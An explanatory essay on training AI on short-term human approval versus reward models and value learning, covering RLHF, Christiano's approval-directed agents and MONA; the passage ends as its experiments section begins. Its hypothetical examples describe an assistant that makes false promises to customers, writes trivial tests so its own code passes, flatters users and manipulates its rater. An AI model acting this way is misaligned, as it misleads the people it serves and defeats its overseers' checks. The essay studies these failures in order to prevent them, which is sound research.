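# Training AI on short-term human approval, compared with learned reward models and value learning

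## Three training targets: approval, learned reward and inferred values

Training an AI system on short-term human approval means having a person rate each thing the system does, at the time or soon after, and adjusting the system to do more of what rates highly. Developers have two main alternatives. They can fit a reward model, a network that predicts the ratings people would give, and train the system to maximize predicted reward, often over a long series of actions. Or they can have the system infer what a person wants from that person's behavior and then act to bring it about, which is called value learning. Working systems combine elements of these methods, so it helps to describe each element separately before comparing the methods.

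### Learning from reward

All three targets can drive reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with the example of a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature (the state) and switches the heater on or off (the action). It then receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 if not. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds the thermostat settles on a sensible policy, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F.

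The strengthening itself is simple arithmetic. A policy-gradient algorithm, the kind behind the best-known work on language models, samples an action *a* in state *s*, receives a score for it, and changes the policy's parameters θ as follows:

θ ← θ + α · score · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, the gradient ∇ points in the direction that raises this probability, and α sets the size of the adjustment. An action with a high score gets a large adjustment and becomes more likely next time. The formula does not depend on how the action got its score.

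Most reinforcement learning looks beyond the reward for a single action and maximises the return, the sum of rewards over a whole sequence:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The optimisation horizon is the number of steps, starting with the current one, whose rewards count when training reinforces an action. In short-horizon, or myopic, optimisation, γ is 0 or the horizon is one step, so only the immediate reward counts.

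Suppose the thermostat's room is at 60°F and needs several steps of heating to get near 70. Switching the heater on and leaving it off both give an immediate reward of 0. Training on the full return favors switching it on, because the return includes the later reward for a warm room. Myopic training on the same reward values the two actions equally. An approval target separates them, because somebody scores switching the heater on as a good move in itself.

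The word "value" has two meanings here, which causes confusion. In reinforcement learning, the value function V(*s*) is the return a policy can expect from state *s* onwards, measured by whatever reward the designer chose. If a sales system is rewarded for star ratings, the state in which a customer has just believed a false promise has a high value in this technical sense. Value learning instead aims at human values, the things people care about.

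### A laptop that disappoints after three weeks

A customer asks a shop's AI assistant for a laptop whose battery lasts a full working day. The shop stocks two laptops, and its product data, which the assistant can read but the customer can't, list ten hours of battery life for the $900 one and no figure for the $600 one. The assistant can promise that the cheaper laptop lasts all day, or it can admit that it has no battery figure for that laptop and point to the more expensive one. The customer will find out the truth after a few weeks of use.

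*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies advice of this kind and scores how each purchase turned out. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest product that meets the requirement, divided by the price paid. If the promise leads the customer to buy the $600 laptop and it dies at lunchtime, the score is −1. If the customer follows the honest advice and buys the $900 laptop, the score is 900/900, or 1. On the day, however, the customer may well give five stars to the promise of a cheap laptop with a wonderful battery and three to the news that such a battery costs another $300.

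An approval target favours the promise if the customer does the rating, but the rater can be somebody else. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines approval feedback as a score that is higher for action *a*₁ than for *a*₂ whenever a person would prefer the system to take *a*₁ in a given state. That preference can reflect everything the person expects to follow. A reviewer at the shop with the product data open would foresee the angry return visit and mark the promise down. A more demanding version is alignment researcher Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent, which takes the action it predicts its rater would score highest on reflection.

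To use a reward model, the shop gathers a few thousand rated conversations, fits a network to them, and trains the assistant on the network's predicted scores. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating what the system should achieve, which the reward model learns from users, from how to achieve it, which reinforcement learning finds. The advice the assistant learns to give depends on which ratings the reward model was trained on. Ratings from the checkout teach the network to predict five stars for the promise, while ratings from a month later teach it to predict one. If the assistant maximises predicted reward over the whole conversation, an early message also gets credit for the scores that come after it. Asking the customer whether anybody truly needs ten hours of battery can then raise the total, because it can make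 a weaker laptop seem good enough two messages later.

Value learning needs no rating of the reply. Inverse reinforcement learning, the classic technique, takes behaviour as input and produces a reward function that would explain it. The assistant would study what the customer has bought, returned and complained about, and infer that a dead battery matters more to this person than $300. It would then choose the reply that leaves the customer with a working laptop in three weeks, whatever the customer thinks of that reply today. This choice depends entirely on the inference, which can be wrong. Somebody who has always bought the cheapest laptop may have been short of money rather than indifferent to batteries. Reward models and inferred preferences both depend on an estimate, and the term "learned value model" covers both.

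### Four choices

Behind the three labels lie four decisions that a developer can make more or less independently.

The rater can score a single action, a whole sequence of actions, or an outcome. In the shop, these are one message, the full conversation, and the state of the laptop after three weeks. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines a single action, or step, as ending wherever the system receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could take into account. A long essay with one grade at the end is therefore one step, while five short messages that each get an answer from the customer are five steps.

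How many later scores count is a separate matter. "Short-term" can mean either that the rater is short-sighted, like the customer at the checkout, or that the training ignores every score after the current one. Farquhar and colleagues combine this kind of training with a far-sighted rater, who scores each step by how useful it looks for the rest of the task. Uesato and colleagues explain that approval already includes the rater's view of the overall consequences, so the system should take the action with the highest expected approval now, with γ at 0.

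Leike and colleagues point out that the training method determines whether the user or the learning algorithm has to identify which early actions led to a later success. When the system maximises a return, the algorithm traces late rewards back to early actions, and the user only has to judge results. When the system looks only one step ahead, the user must recognise good early actions and also becomes responsible for avoiding long-term harm.

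The choice between training on human scores directly and training on a predictor of those scores is largely a question of cost. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) observed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to rate all of it would be too expensive. A network trained to imitate the raters can rate it instead. The network makes errors of its own, but using one doesn't by itself change what is being measured, since a network trained on approval ratings predicts approval.

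Ratings also depend on what the rater can see. A rater gives a foresight rating based on what they expect an action to lead to, and a hindsight rating after seeing a real or simulated outcome. But even a rater who waits three weeks may still never see the product data, and so never learn whether the assistant lied or guessed. This condition, in which the rater sees only part of what the system did or caused, is called partial observability. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that lack of time or attention can have the same effect even when all the information is available.

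### Where standard RLHF fits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made approval ratings central to chat assistants. Casper and colleagues divide it into feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation. People compare or score samples of the model's output, and a second network, the reward model, learns to imitate their evaluations. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods carried over to ChatGPT, Lambert gives about 33,000 prompts for fitting the reward model and 31,000 for policy optimisation. Current models also go through other stages, including reinforcement learning on maths and code problems where a program can check the answer.

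Standard RLHF usually has a horizon of one reply. The prompt comes from a dataset, the reply ends the episode, and nothing the model writes affects which prompt comes next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a bandit problem, in which an entire response counts as one action with one reward. It contrasts this with the usual set-up in control tasks, where the reward for a run is the sum of the rewards for its individual steps. Within a reply, the model is still trained to look ahead. It produces text in small pieces called tokens, and developers generally set γ to 1 so that the score counts fully for every token in the reply. Developers can also lengthen the horizon by modelling a conversation of several turns as one long episode.

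The usual chat assistant is already trained on short-term approval, through a reward model. Casper and colleagues warn that the reward model learns from what people approve, which doesn't directly measure what is good for them. Such a system pursues a prediction of approval, so asking whether it pursues approval or a learned reward makes little sense.

The same ingredients can also be used to train over a long horizon. Christiano and colleagues built a system for video games and simulated robots in which people compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long. A network learned from these comparisons to predict a reward for each moment, and the policy learned to maximise the sum of those predictions over a period much longer than a clip.

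| System | What the rater scores | Later scores that count | Direct or predicted | What the rater sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, games and robots | Pairs of short clips | Those in the rest of the run | Predicted | The clips |
| Standard RLHF for chat | Whole replies | Usually none | Predicted | Prompt and replies |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Each step, with its expected usefulness | None | Either | The step, before its consequences |
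| Liang and colleagues | Whole consultations | None after the consultation | Predicted in one version, no separate reward model in another | The consultation and a simulated outcome |

The bottom two rows differ most in the last column. Liang and colleagues want raters to see outcomes, at least simulated ones, whereas Farquhar and colleagues want to keep outcomes from raters.

### Reward hacking in one step or several

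A system can score highly without behaving well under any of these arrangements. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. The false promise about the battery is an example, assuming the shop wants customers to still be happy after three weeks.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward on its own. Flattery, which the technical literature calls sycophancy, is an everyday example. Somebody shows an assistant a weak business plan, the assistant calls it excellent, and that person gives the answer a top rating. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high return over several steps, including at least two that are each necessary but not sufficient alone.

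In programming, for example, suppose an assistant first writes the tests that a program has to pass, and a reviewer checks that each test is correct. The assistant then writes the program and is scored on the share of tests the program passes. If the assistant writes correct but trivial tests and a program that handles only trivial cases, it gets full marks. The easy tests gain nothing extra by themselves, since the reviewer would have accepted demanding ones too, but the program would have failed demanding tests.

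Farquhar and colleagues expect this kind of scheme to be much harder to catch than a single bad action, because early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones and can lead to situations no rater has seen before. Whether a hack is single-step or multi-step depends on where the steps are divided. If the assistant had submitted the tests and program together for one score, the same trick would have been single-step reward hacking, and shortening the optimisation horizon would not have discouraged it.

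## Choosing actions by predicted human approval

Paul Christiano suggested that an AI system could choose each action by predicting what a person would think of it. Most people writing about AI safety in 2014 assumed instead that advanced systems would pursue goals, and asked how to make those goals agreeable to humans. In *Approval directed agents*, the copy of Christiano's essay on the wiki Arbital, an AI agent called Arthur estimates the rating that a person called Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

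Hugh never has to give most of these ratings, because Arthur, and any number of agents like it, can work from predictions of his judgment. Christiano's agent uses a prediction of approval each time it acts, whereas a chat model trained with standard RLHF no longer uses any ratings once its training is finished.

Christiano considered several ways to program such an agent. The easiest requires a system that can answer questions in ordinary language. For each action, the program asks the system what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give it if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. It then picks the action with the highest expected score. In a harder version, the agent learns only from examples. Hugh scores some actions, including ones the agent didn't take, and the agent extrapolates to new ones. Christiano found this version promising but wouldn't have used it where the stakes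 were high.

### The limit set by the rater's ability

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and its human overseer, Hugh, so the less able of the two limits the quality of the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent plays chess and finds a queen sacrifice that wins in twelve moves. If Hugh would still think the sacrifice was a blunder after studying it for a long time, the agent plays something else, whereas an agent that maximised its chance of winning would play the sacrifice.

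Christiano argues that a chess program guided by Hugh's predicted approval need not be limited to Hugh's own level of play. The imagined Hugh whose approval it predicts can think about a single move for far longer than any game would allow, with powerful computers, assistants and even hindsight. He can also rate much smaller decisions, such as which line of play the program should explore next. If the program makes billions of these choices a second, and each reflects careful thought by Hugh, the program could play much better than the real Hugh does.

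Christiano also expected the limit to rise over time. An early agent could advise Hugh while he rates, help him design a better rating process, or act as the rater for a more powerful successor. Each upgrade requires only that the current rater can recognise a better rater and approves the change. In a follow-up essay on Arbital, he added that people needn't be quite as clever as the systems they rate. A person could take a few days to evaluate a decision an AI made in seconds, or leave the evaluation to people they trust, such as a company's engineers.

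This is harder to believe for work that no person yet understands. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) considers an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's later scheme for training a series of systems with help from their predecessors.) The AI's plan might depend on a physical concept nobody has heard of. The human would have no opinion of that plan, so a predictor trained on current human judgment would have no basis for a prediction. Extra hours of thought would help only if Hugh could learn the concept in that time, probably from the AI whose plan he was judging.

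Christiano listed a version of this problem first among his three main concerns. He asked whether an approval-directed agent could be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful rater, and said he was cautiously optimistic.

### Crossing a bridge that might collapse

Even a well-informed rater can lead an agent to take a dangerous risk by scoring actions in the wrong way. In Christiano's example, the agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes that Hugh, the rater, knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose Hugh scores the best action 1 and every other action 0. Crossing is best if the bridge will hold, and a detour is best otherwise. The agent therefore expects a score of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, so it drives onto the bridge.

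The trouble is that these scores reward the action most likely to be best, however terrible the result when it isn't. The agent would still cross if the chance of collapse were 49%. Christiano's remedies are to score an action by what the agent knew when it chose, or to let the scores reflect how good or bad each result would be. Under the second, Hugh takes off only a little for needless caution and a great deal for driving into a river. With 0.995 for the detour as an illustrative figure, the sums come out as follows:

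| How Hugh scores | Expected score for crossing | Expected score for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Best action 1, anything else 0 | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |
| Safe crossing 1, detour 0.995, collapse 0 | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 | 0.995 |

The agent now chooses the detour, as it would if the detour had any score above 0.99. Scoring by what the agent knew also favours the detour, since the agent could not have known that the bridge was safe. Christiano recommended both remedies, and noted that they are easier to apply if Hugh understands what the agent is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

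### Advantages over specifying a goal

Christiano argued that approval would let designers put off decisions that a goal-directed system might make permanent. Such a system may never correct a wrong goal, a bad decision theory (the rules for turning beliefs into choices) or bad priors (its assumptions before it sees evidence). An approval-directed agent can change its reasoning, its design and even its rater whenever Hugh would approve of the change. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, which Christiano wrote about a year later, extends the argument to philosophical puzzles about infinities and tiny probabilities. If a theory recommends something repugnant, Hugh will predictably reject it, so nobody has to find the right theory first.

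Someone still has to specify who Hugh is and what it means for him to consider an action at length. Long reflection might change him, and he could come to care less about the real world or decide that he is living in a simulation. Christiano thought a few hours at a desk under normal conditions would be safer. If a programmer specified the wrong rater by accident, a clever enough impostor would approve of actions that looked reasonable to the real Hugh, to avoid discovery. Christiano thought such an impostor was unlikely, because a failed description of Hugh would rarely describe someone else of equal intelligence. The agent can correct only the flaws that its rater would recognise, but an agent with a fixed goal could not correct even those.

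Christiano's second claim is that approval fails gracefully. If Hugh barely looked at actions before rating them, Christiano expected the agent to do careless work, which Hugh would soon notice. A system with a slightly wrong goal could be far worse, because it would have a reason to hide the error and resist correction.

But careless ratings can be consistently wrong as well as uninformative. An agent that predicted the laptop customer's ratings well would make the false promise every time, and nobody would notice for weeks. Christiano thought that Hugh would miss a mistake only if he deliberately approved of actions that hid it, but the customer approves of the concealment without knowing it. The argument still implies that the damage is limited, because the assistant gains nothing by sabotaging the returns desk unless its raters would approve of that too. An agent whose goal was to prevent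 laptop returns might well gain from it.

The third advantage is that the rater's job is less demanding. Hugh needs to know only what the AI knows to judge an action, whereas judging a possible future directly might require him to evaluate billions of years of history and societies stranger to him than ours would be to the first farmers. In Christiano's example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, not which one actually does, using at least as much evidence and thinking time as the AI has.

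For a powerful system, however, "only what the AI knows" may be a great deal. Even the laptop customer knows too little to rate the shop assistant's advice properly. Christiano saw it as a key question for the field whether people could use AI assistants to understand everything their systems understand.

### Act-based agents

In his follow-up essay, Christiano grouped approval-directed agents with systems that imitate what a user would tell them to do, and with narrow value learners, which infer what a user would prefer them to do next. He called all of these act-based agents, a name he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher. They serve a person's short-term preferences about what to do now and leave long-term aims to the person.

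Christiano acknowledged that the boundary is blurry. A chess player can have preferences about castling, keeping a bishop, winning the game, earning respect for winning and living a fulfilling life. Each is a little broader than the one before, and Christiano didn't know exactly where along this scale the benefits of being act-based would disappear.

Christiano's main argument for such agents is that even a crude model of people gets the most important predictions right. An agent needs only a vague understanding of humans to guess that a user won't approve of being killed. A slightly better model also predicts that people dislike being manipulated and like their systems to ask when unsure. Christiano compared good behaviour to the centre of a huge crater. A system that lands anywhere in the crater will move towards the centre because it will ask questions and accept corrections.

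The same reasoning applies to Arbital's discussion of corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. A system that has been firmly told to shut down, but believes it could do more good by continuing, shuts down if the user would rate shutting down more highly. Christiano also discussed Yudkowsky's case of an AI that considers dismantling the user's brain to learn everything it contains. The AI would not need to be very intelligent to predict that the user would disapprove of this plan.

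Yudkowsky doubted that learned models of people would be so dependable. According to a comment by Christiano on Arbital, he objected that a predictor might explain human choices with a general rule, such as "people approve of whatever maximises expected utility", but use a slightly wrong idea of utility. The rule could fit ordinary choices well, yet imply in an unusual situation that people would approve of an action that kills them. The agent would then take that action.

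Christiano replied that the prediction that people would approve of an action that kills them would seem comically bad to a human. He said the question was whether it seems that way only because we are humans predicting other humans. He thought a machine could also learn that people don't generally endorse such actions.

The disagreement was partly about how much to leave to learning. In another exchange on Arbital, Christiano considered a user who asks an AI to paint all the cars pink. He wanted the AI to treat the request as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of, and to use human judgments to learn that people reject plans with huge side effects. He said it was an empirical question which of these lessons would be hard to learn, and pointed out that hand-written rules had a poor record compared with learning.

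Yudkowsky answered that the evidence might not arrive in time. Christiano could expect better prediction to fix simple systems that behaved badly, while Yudkowsky could object that good behavior in tests resembling the training was weak evidence about how a much more powerful system would behave in new circumstances. He was happy for people to try both approaches. His reply identifies a weakness in the crater argument, which depends on a model's predictions being accurate in situations where nobody can safely check them.

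### Fooling the rater

A more basic objection is that an agent that always takes the highest-rated action is still maximising something. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, a short survey of the debate, Rice asks whether such an agent is goal-directed after all and so has the usual reasons to trick its rater.

Maximising makes errors in the predictor more dangerous. Suppose a predictor rates a million possible actions sensibly except for one disastrous action, which it scores above all the others. An agent that picks at random would almost never choose that action, but an agent that searches for the highest score will choose it every time. Ryan Carey similarly wrote in a comment on Arbital that if an agent samples from the sorts of things people do, actions close to good ones may also be good, but a strong search can still find actions with unforeseen high scores and catastrophic results.

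The search can exploit weaknesses in people as well as in the predictor. If Hugh reviews proposed actions, the highest-scoring proposal may be one that distorts his judgment as he reads it. Christiano acknowledged this risk in *Abstract approval-direction* and said that some researchers considered it a deal-breaker. He added that the incentive applies only to showing Hugh an action, and that the agent gains nothing from the effects of carrying it out.

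Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, explains how approval direction can discourage manipulation. A simple reward-seeking system has an incentive to wirehead, or seize control of its own reward signal. A designer can remove that incentive by having the system judge every plan by its current goals, since a plan to rewrite those goals usually looks bad under them. But if the goal is to please a human, the system can still manipulate the human, which Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading. Approval-directed agents address this in a similar way, by asking the human to judge each action, since a person who hasn't yet been brainwashed will usually object to a plan to brainwash them.

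In a hypothetical example, Hugh currently scores "leave Hugh alone" at 0.8 and "manipulate Hugh" at 0.1, but after being manipulated he would score them at 0.1 and 0.9. A system that maximises the next score it receives compares 0.8 from the present Hugh with 0.9 from the manipulated Hugh, so it manipulates him. An approval-directed agent compares both actions using the scores the same Hugh would give. If that is the present Hugh, the agent leaves him alone, because 0.8 is higher than 0.1.

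The protection is weaker if the agent learns from scores that Hugh enters later. Let *p* be the agent's estimated probability that somebody will have manipulated Hugh by then. The expected score is 0.8 − 0.7*p* for leaving him alone and 0.1 + 0.8*p* for manipulating him. Manipulation has the higher expected score once *p* passes about 47%, so an agent that already expects to manipulate Hugh has a reason to do it. Christiano noted in his first essay that such an agent's choices depend on its predictions about its own behaviour. He also worried that an outsider might access the system and enter fraudulent scores.

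Another defence is to make the actions small. As Rice summarises Christiano's replies, an agent that chooses one action at a time won't follow a long plan to brainwash its rater unless every step wins approval separately. How much this helps depends on what counts as one action, because an action as broad as "help me stay in control" could include almost anything, while "send this email" leaves little room for such a plan.

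Demski raised two further problems, which *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* still treats as unsolved eight years later. A real person can't inspect the billions of plans that a powerful system may consider, so a learned imitation must do it, and the imitation can come to differ from the person. The agent must also compete with systems that plan ahead without waiting for humans to understand their plans. The 2026 essay rejects iterated amplification as an answer to either problem but keeps the original idea because something similar happens in people. For example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by deceiving him, but imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan and so is less inclined to try it. The analogy suggests that imagined approval can guide an intelligent mind, but the essay leaves open whether it leads to a safe way of building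 AI.

### Goals inside the predictor

Predicting a thoughtful person is hard and may require planning. For example, the predictor must choose which calculations to run, and it may choose them because they lead to accurate predictions. The agent would then contain a goal-directed part even if its outward behaviour followed Hugh's approval. Rice describes the fear that such parts could eventually overpower the system around them.

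Christiano's *Approval directed agents* proposed using approval to guide the agent's internal decisions as well as its outward actions. The agent would run a calculation because Hugh, its human overseer, would rate running it highly. As an example, Christiano described a program he had recently written that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B", trained a model to predict his labels, and had it ask him when it was unsure. A computer can't check what Hugh thinks every time it moves a number from one register to another, so simple operations would just follow code that somebody had chosen because it tended to produce approved behaviour.

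Christiano expected internal approval to also help with the problem of fooling the rater. An agent might be able to find an action that Hugh would rate highly only because he misunderstood it. But Hugh would disapprove of the internal step of looking for such actions, so the agent wouldn't look. This works if Hugh can judge the internal steps correctly, but he could misjudge them too, and a line of machine reasoning may be harder to understand than the action it leads to.

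In 2014 Christiano said that whether an intelligent approval-directed agent could be built without internal goals was probably the most important question for further research. He later argued that goal-directed parts might be tolerable anyway. If every part works towards the final action's approval score, a badly designed part can't easily cause a bad action, because a bad action would score badly. The exceptions he could think of were far-fetched, such as an outsider blackmailing the agent's memory manager into forgetting an important fact. However, this argument depends on the approval score being right, and the score might come from a predictor with goals of its own.

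### What Christiano withdrew

In the original essay, Christiano said that black-box search probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents. In this approach, developers try out many possible agents and keep the ones that behave best, with little idea how they work inside. He gave three reasons for pessimism: data on human approval are scarce, developers can't control the agent's internal reasoning, and an agent that earns approval in tests may not seek it elsewhere. He observed that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but people don't reliably maximise it.

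Christiano later attached a note withdrawing this conclusion. He now thought developers could probably make approval-directed agents with powerful black-box search or with stochastic gradient descent, which trains modern neural networks through repeated small adjustments. In a second note, he said it was possible to aim for systems trained almost entirely in this way, which most resembled the learning-from-examples version that had made him uneasy. He didn't claim to have a solution, and said his main priority was either to make approval direction work in this setting or to find out exactly what prevented it.

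Under gradient descent, approval becomes a training signal, and developers have to choose an optimisation horizon. MONA uses a horizon of one step. David Lindner explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the score for that step adds its immediate result to the rater's judgment of its long-term merit.

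## Optimising only the next rating

If a rating already takes the future into account, training should count the future only once. Suppose a reviewer scores each step of a project by how much it will help the finished product. A training method that adds up the scores counts the product ten times in a ten-step project and twenty times in a twenty-step one, so the system can raise its total by taking longer. Researchers who trained agents with human feedback ran into this problem long before anyone tried MONA on a language model.

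### Ratings that already look ahead

As UT Austin describes it, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) learns to predict a person's ratings, matching each slightly delayed rating to the recent behaviour it refers to. At each step, it takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It does not add up ratings over time or consider how the action will affect later states, so its discount factor, γ, is 0. This works if the person rates each action with its long-term effects in mind, which means supervising the agent in detail.

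COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) starts from a more precise idea of what people's ratings mean. Trainers tend to praise a decision that improves on the agent's recent ones and to criticise one that is worse, so the same move can earn a beginner praise and an expert criticism. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed that such feedback measures an action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's usual choice:

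A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Q(*s*, *a*) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and follows its usual policy afterwards. V(*s*) is the return it can expect if it follows that policy from the start, and the advantage is Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*). COACH uses the person's feedback in place of the advantage in the policy-gradient formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses feedback of −1, 0 or 1, with an algorithm that allows for the trainer's reaction time. A delay of just over a second worked there, compared with 0.2 seconds in the original COACH experiments.

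An action's advantage already includes its long-term effects, because Q does. If a policy chooses equally often between two actions with expected returns of 0.7 and 0.3, V is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2, which average zero. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that the advantages also average zero at every later step, as long as the agent follows its current policy. On average, later ratings therefore add no information about the current action, but they make individual training samples noisier.

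Comparisons between clips of behaviour may contain the same kind of judgment. Developers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) asked what a network learns if people instead prefer the clip with less regret, the amount by which its actions fall short of the best ones available. The network learns the advantage relative to an optimal policy, which is 0 for the best action and negative for anything worse. Using these numbers as rewards does no harm if they are exact, since an agent gets the highest possible total, 0, by taking the best action every time. Knox and colleagues investigated this as a possible reason why the usual method works so well even though it describes human preferences poorly.

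Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show where zero should be on a network's scoring scale. If the network adds 0.5 to its score for every moment, both clips gain the same amount, so it predicts the same preference. But a system that sums the scores over a whole run gains an extra 0.5 for every additional moment it keeps the run going.

### Pacing up and down a corridor

In a hypothetical task, an agent starts five steps from a goal at the end of a corridor. A trainer gives it +1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal. Going straight to the goal earns 5. The agent can instead take four steps forward and then alternate steps back and forward. After 100 steps it has moved forward 52 times and back 48 times, so it has earned 52 and is still one step short of the goal.

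Training an agent to maximise its total rating favours pacing back and forth. An agent that maximises only the next rating goes straight to the goal, because a step forward is always rated 1 and a step back 0.

Discounting future rewards helps only if the discount is steep. When the agent is one step from the goal, finishing earns 1. Stepping back, stepping forward and then finishing earns 0 + γ + γ², where γ is the discount factor. This total is more than 1 when γ is above about 0.62, and reinforcement learning often uses values close to 1.

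Knox and Stone had observed that people give more positive than negative feedback, so an agent that counts distant rewards can gain more reward by going round in circles. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), they called this the problem of positive circuits. Their experiments indicated that tasks with a goal and a definite end need a low discount factor (γ) when the reward comes from a human.

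A trainer could also fix the corridor by giving −1 for each step back. Every route to the goal would then earn 5, so pacing would gain nothing. Another solution is to return the agent to the start whenever it reaches the goal and let it continue. It would then earn 1 per step by repeatedly walking to the goal and only about 0.5 per step by pacing. Long-horizon learning has worked in user studies with continuing tasks of this kind. But both solutions require the designer to notice the problem, and the first also requires the trainer to get the size of the ratings right. A one-step learner only needs the better action to have the higher rating.

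### The MONA objective

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, uses the same one-step horizon for agents whose plans people may be unable to follow. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training at step *i* looks for the action that maximises

r(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + E[γ r(*sᵢ₊₁*, *aᵢ₊₁*) + γ² r(*sᵢ₊₂*, *aᵢ₊₂*) + … ]

where E means the expected value and the sum continues to the end of the episode. MONA replaces everything in the square brackets with a judgment made now:

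rᴵ(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + rᴬ(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval reward, the rater's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues say that a single score can combine the two, as it does in their language-model experiments. But they say the approval must not depend on the action's actual consequences. In one of their tests, hacking returned when it did.

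A MONA agent can still carry out long plans. It might draft an outline because the rater expects a good outline to lead to a good report. But later rewards that the rater did not foresee no longer reinforce the choice of outline. If the rater correctly estimates what the best possible policy would achieve from each point onwards, MONA finds an optimal policy. If the rater can only estimate what they would achieve themselves, the resulting policy still does at least as well as they would. Both results assume that training finds the highest-scoring action.

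Farquhar and colleagues state MONA's effect on incentives as Theorem 3.1. An agent has a control incentive over part of the world if it could get a higher score by controlling that part directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent at step *i* has a control incentive over every state and reward from that step to the end of the episode. Under MONA, it has a control incentive over the current state *sᵢ* and the current rewards rᴵ and rᴬ, but not over any later state or reward.

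The proof uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive over something exactly when a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards that decision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the next state, which affects the one after that, and each state affects a reward in the total. MONA leaves the states connected in the same way, but later rewards no longer count towards the current decision or affect anything that does, so the chains leading to them create no control incentive.

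The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval reward for the current step. It can gain by making the rater believe that an action will turn out well, as the shop assistant does with its promise about the battery.

### Good tests and trivial tests

The earlier example of an assistant that writes easy tests for its own code illustrates the difference between the two objectives. Suppose the reviewer gives good tests 0.9, then gives the code written to satisfy them 0.6 because it fails some of them. Trivial tests get 0.8, perhaps because the reviewer finds them a little thin, and the code then gets 1.0.

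| | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Total with γ = 1 | What MONA counts when choosing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

For other discount factors, the totals are 0.9 + 0.6γ for good tests and 0.8 + 1.0γ for trivial ones. Trivial tests have the higher total when 0.4γ > 0.1, so full-horizon training favours them for any γ above 0.25. MONA favours the good tests, and at the second step it trains the assistant to write the best code it can for whatever tests it has.

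Under MONA, the reviewer's small preference for good tests determines which tests the assistant learns to write. If both sets scored 0.9, MONA would favour neither, and the assistant's choice would depend on its initial habits. If the trivial tests scored higher, for instance because simple tests contain fewer mistakes, MONA would reinforce those. Under full-horizon training, the reviewer's preference has to outweigh everything the assistant can gain later from trivial tests. Farquhar and colleagues' version of this task gave the test score a tenth of the weight of the code score, which would lower the threshold in the example from 0.25 to 0.025.

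### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, each designed so that a multi-step hack would increase reward. Both methods received the same ratings in each task, so any difference in results came from how far ahead they optimised.

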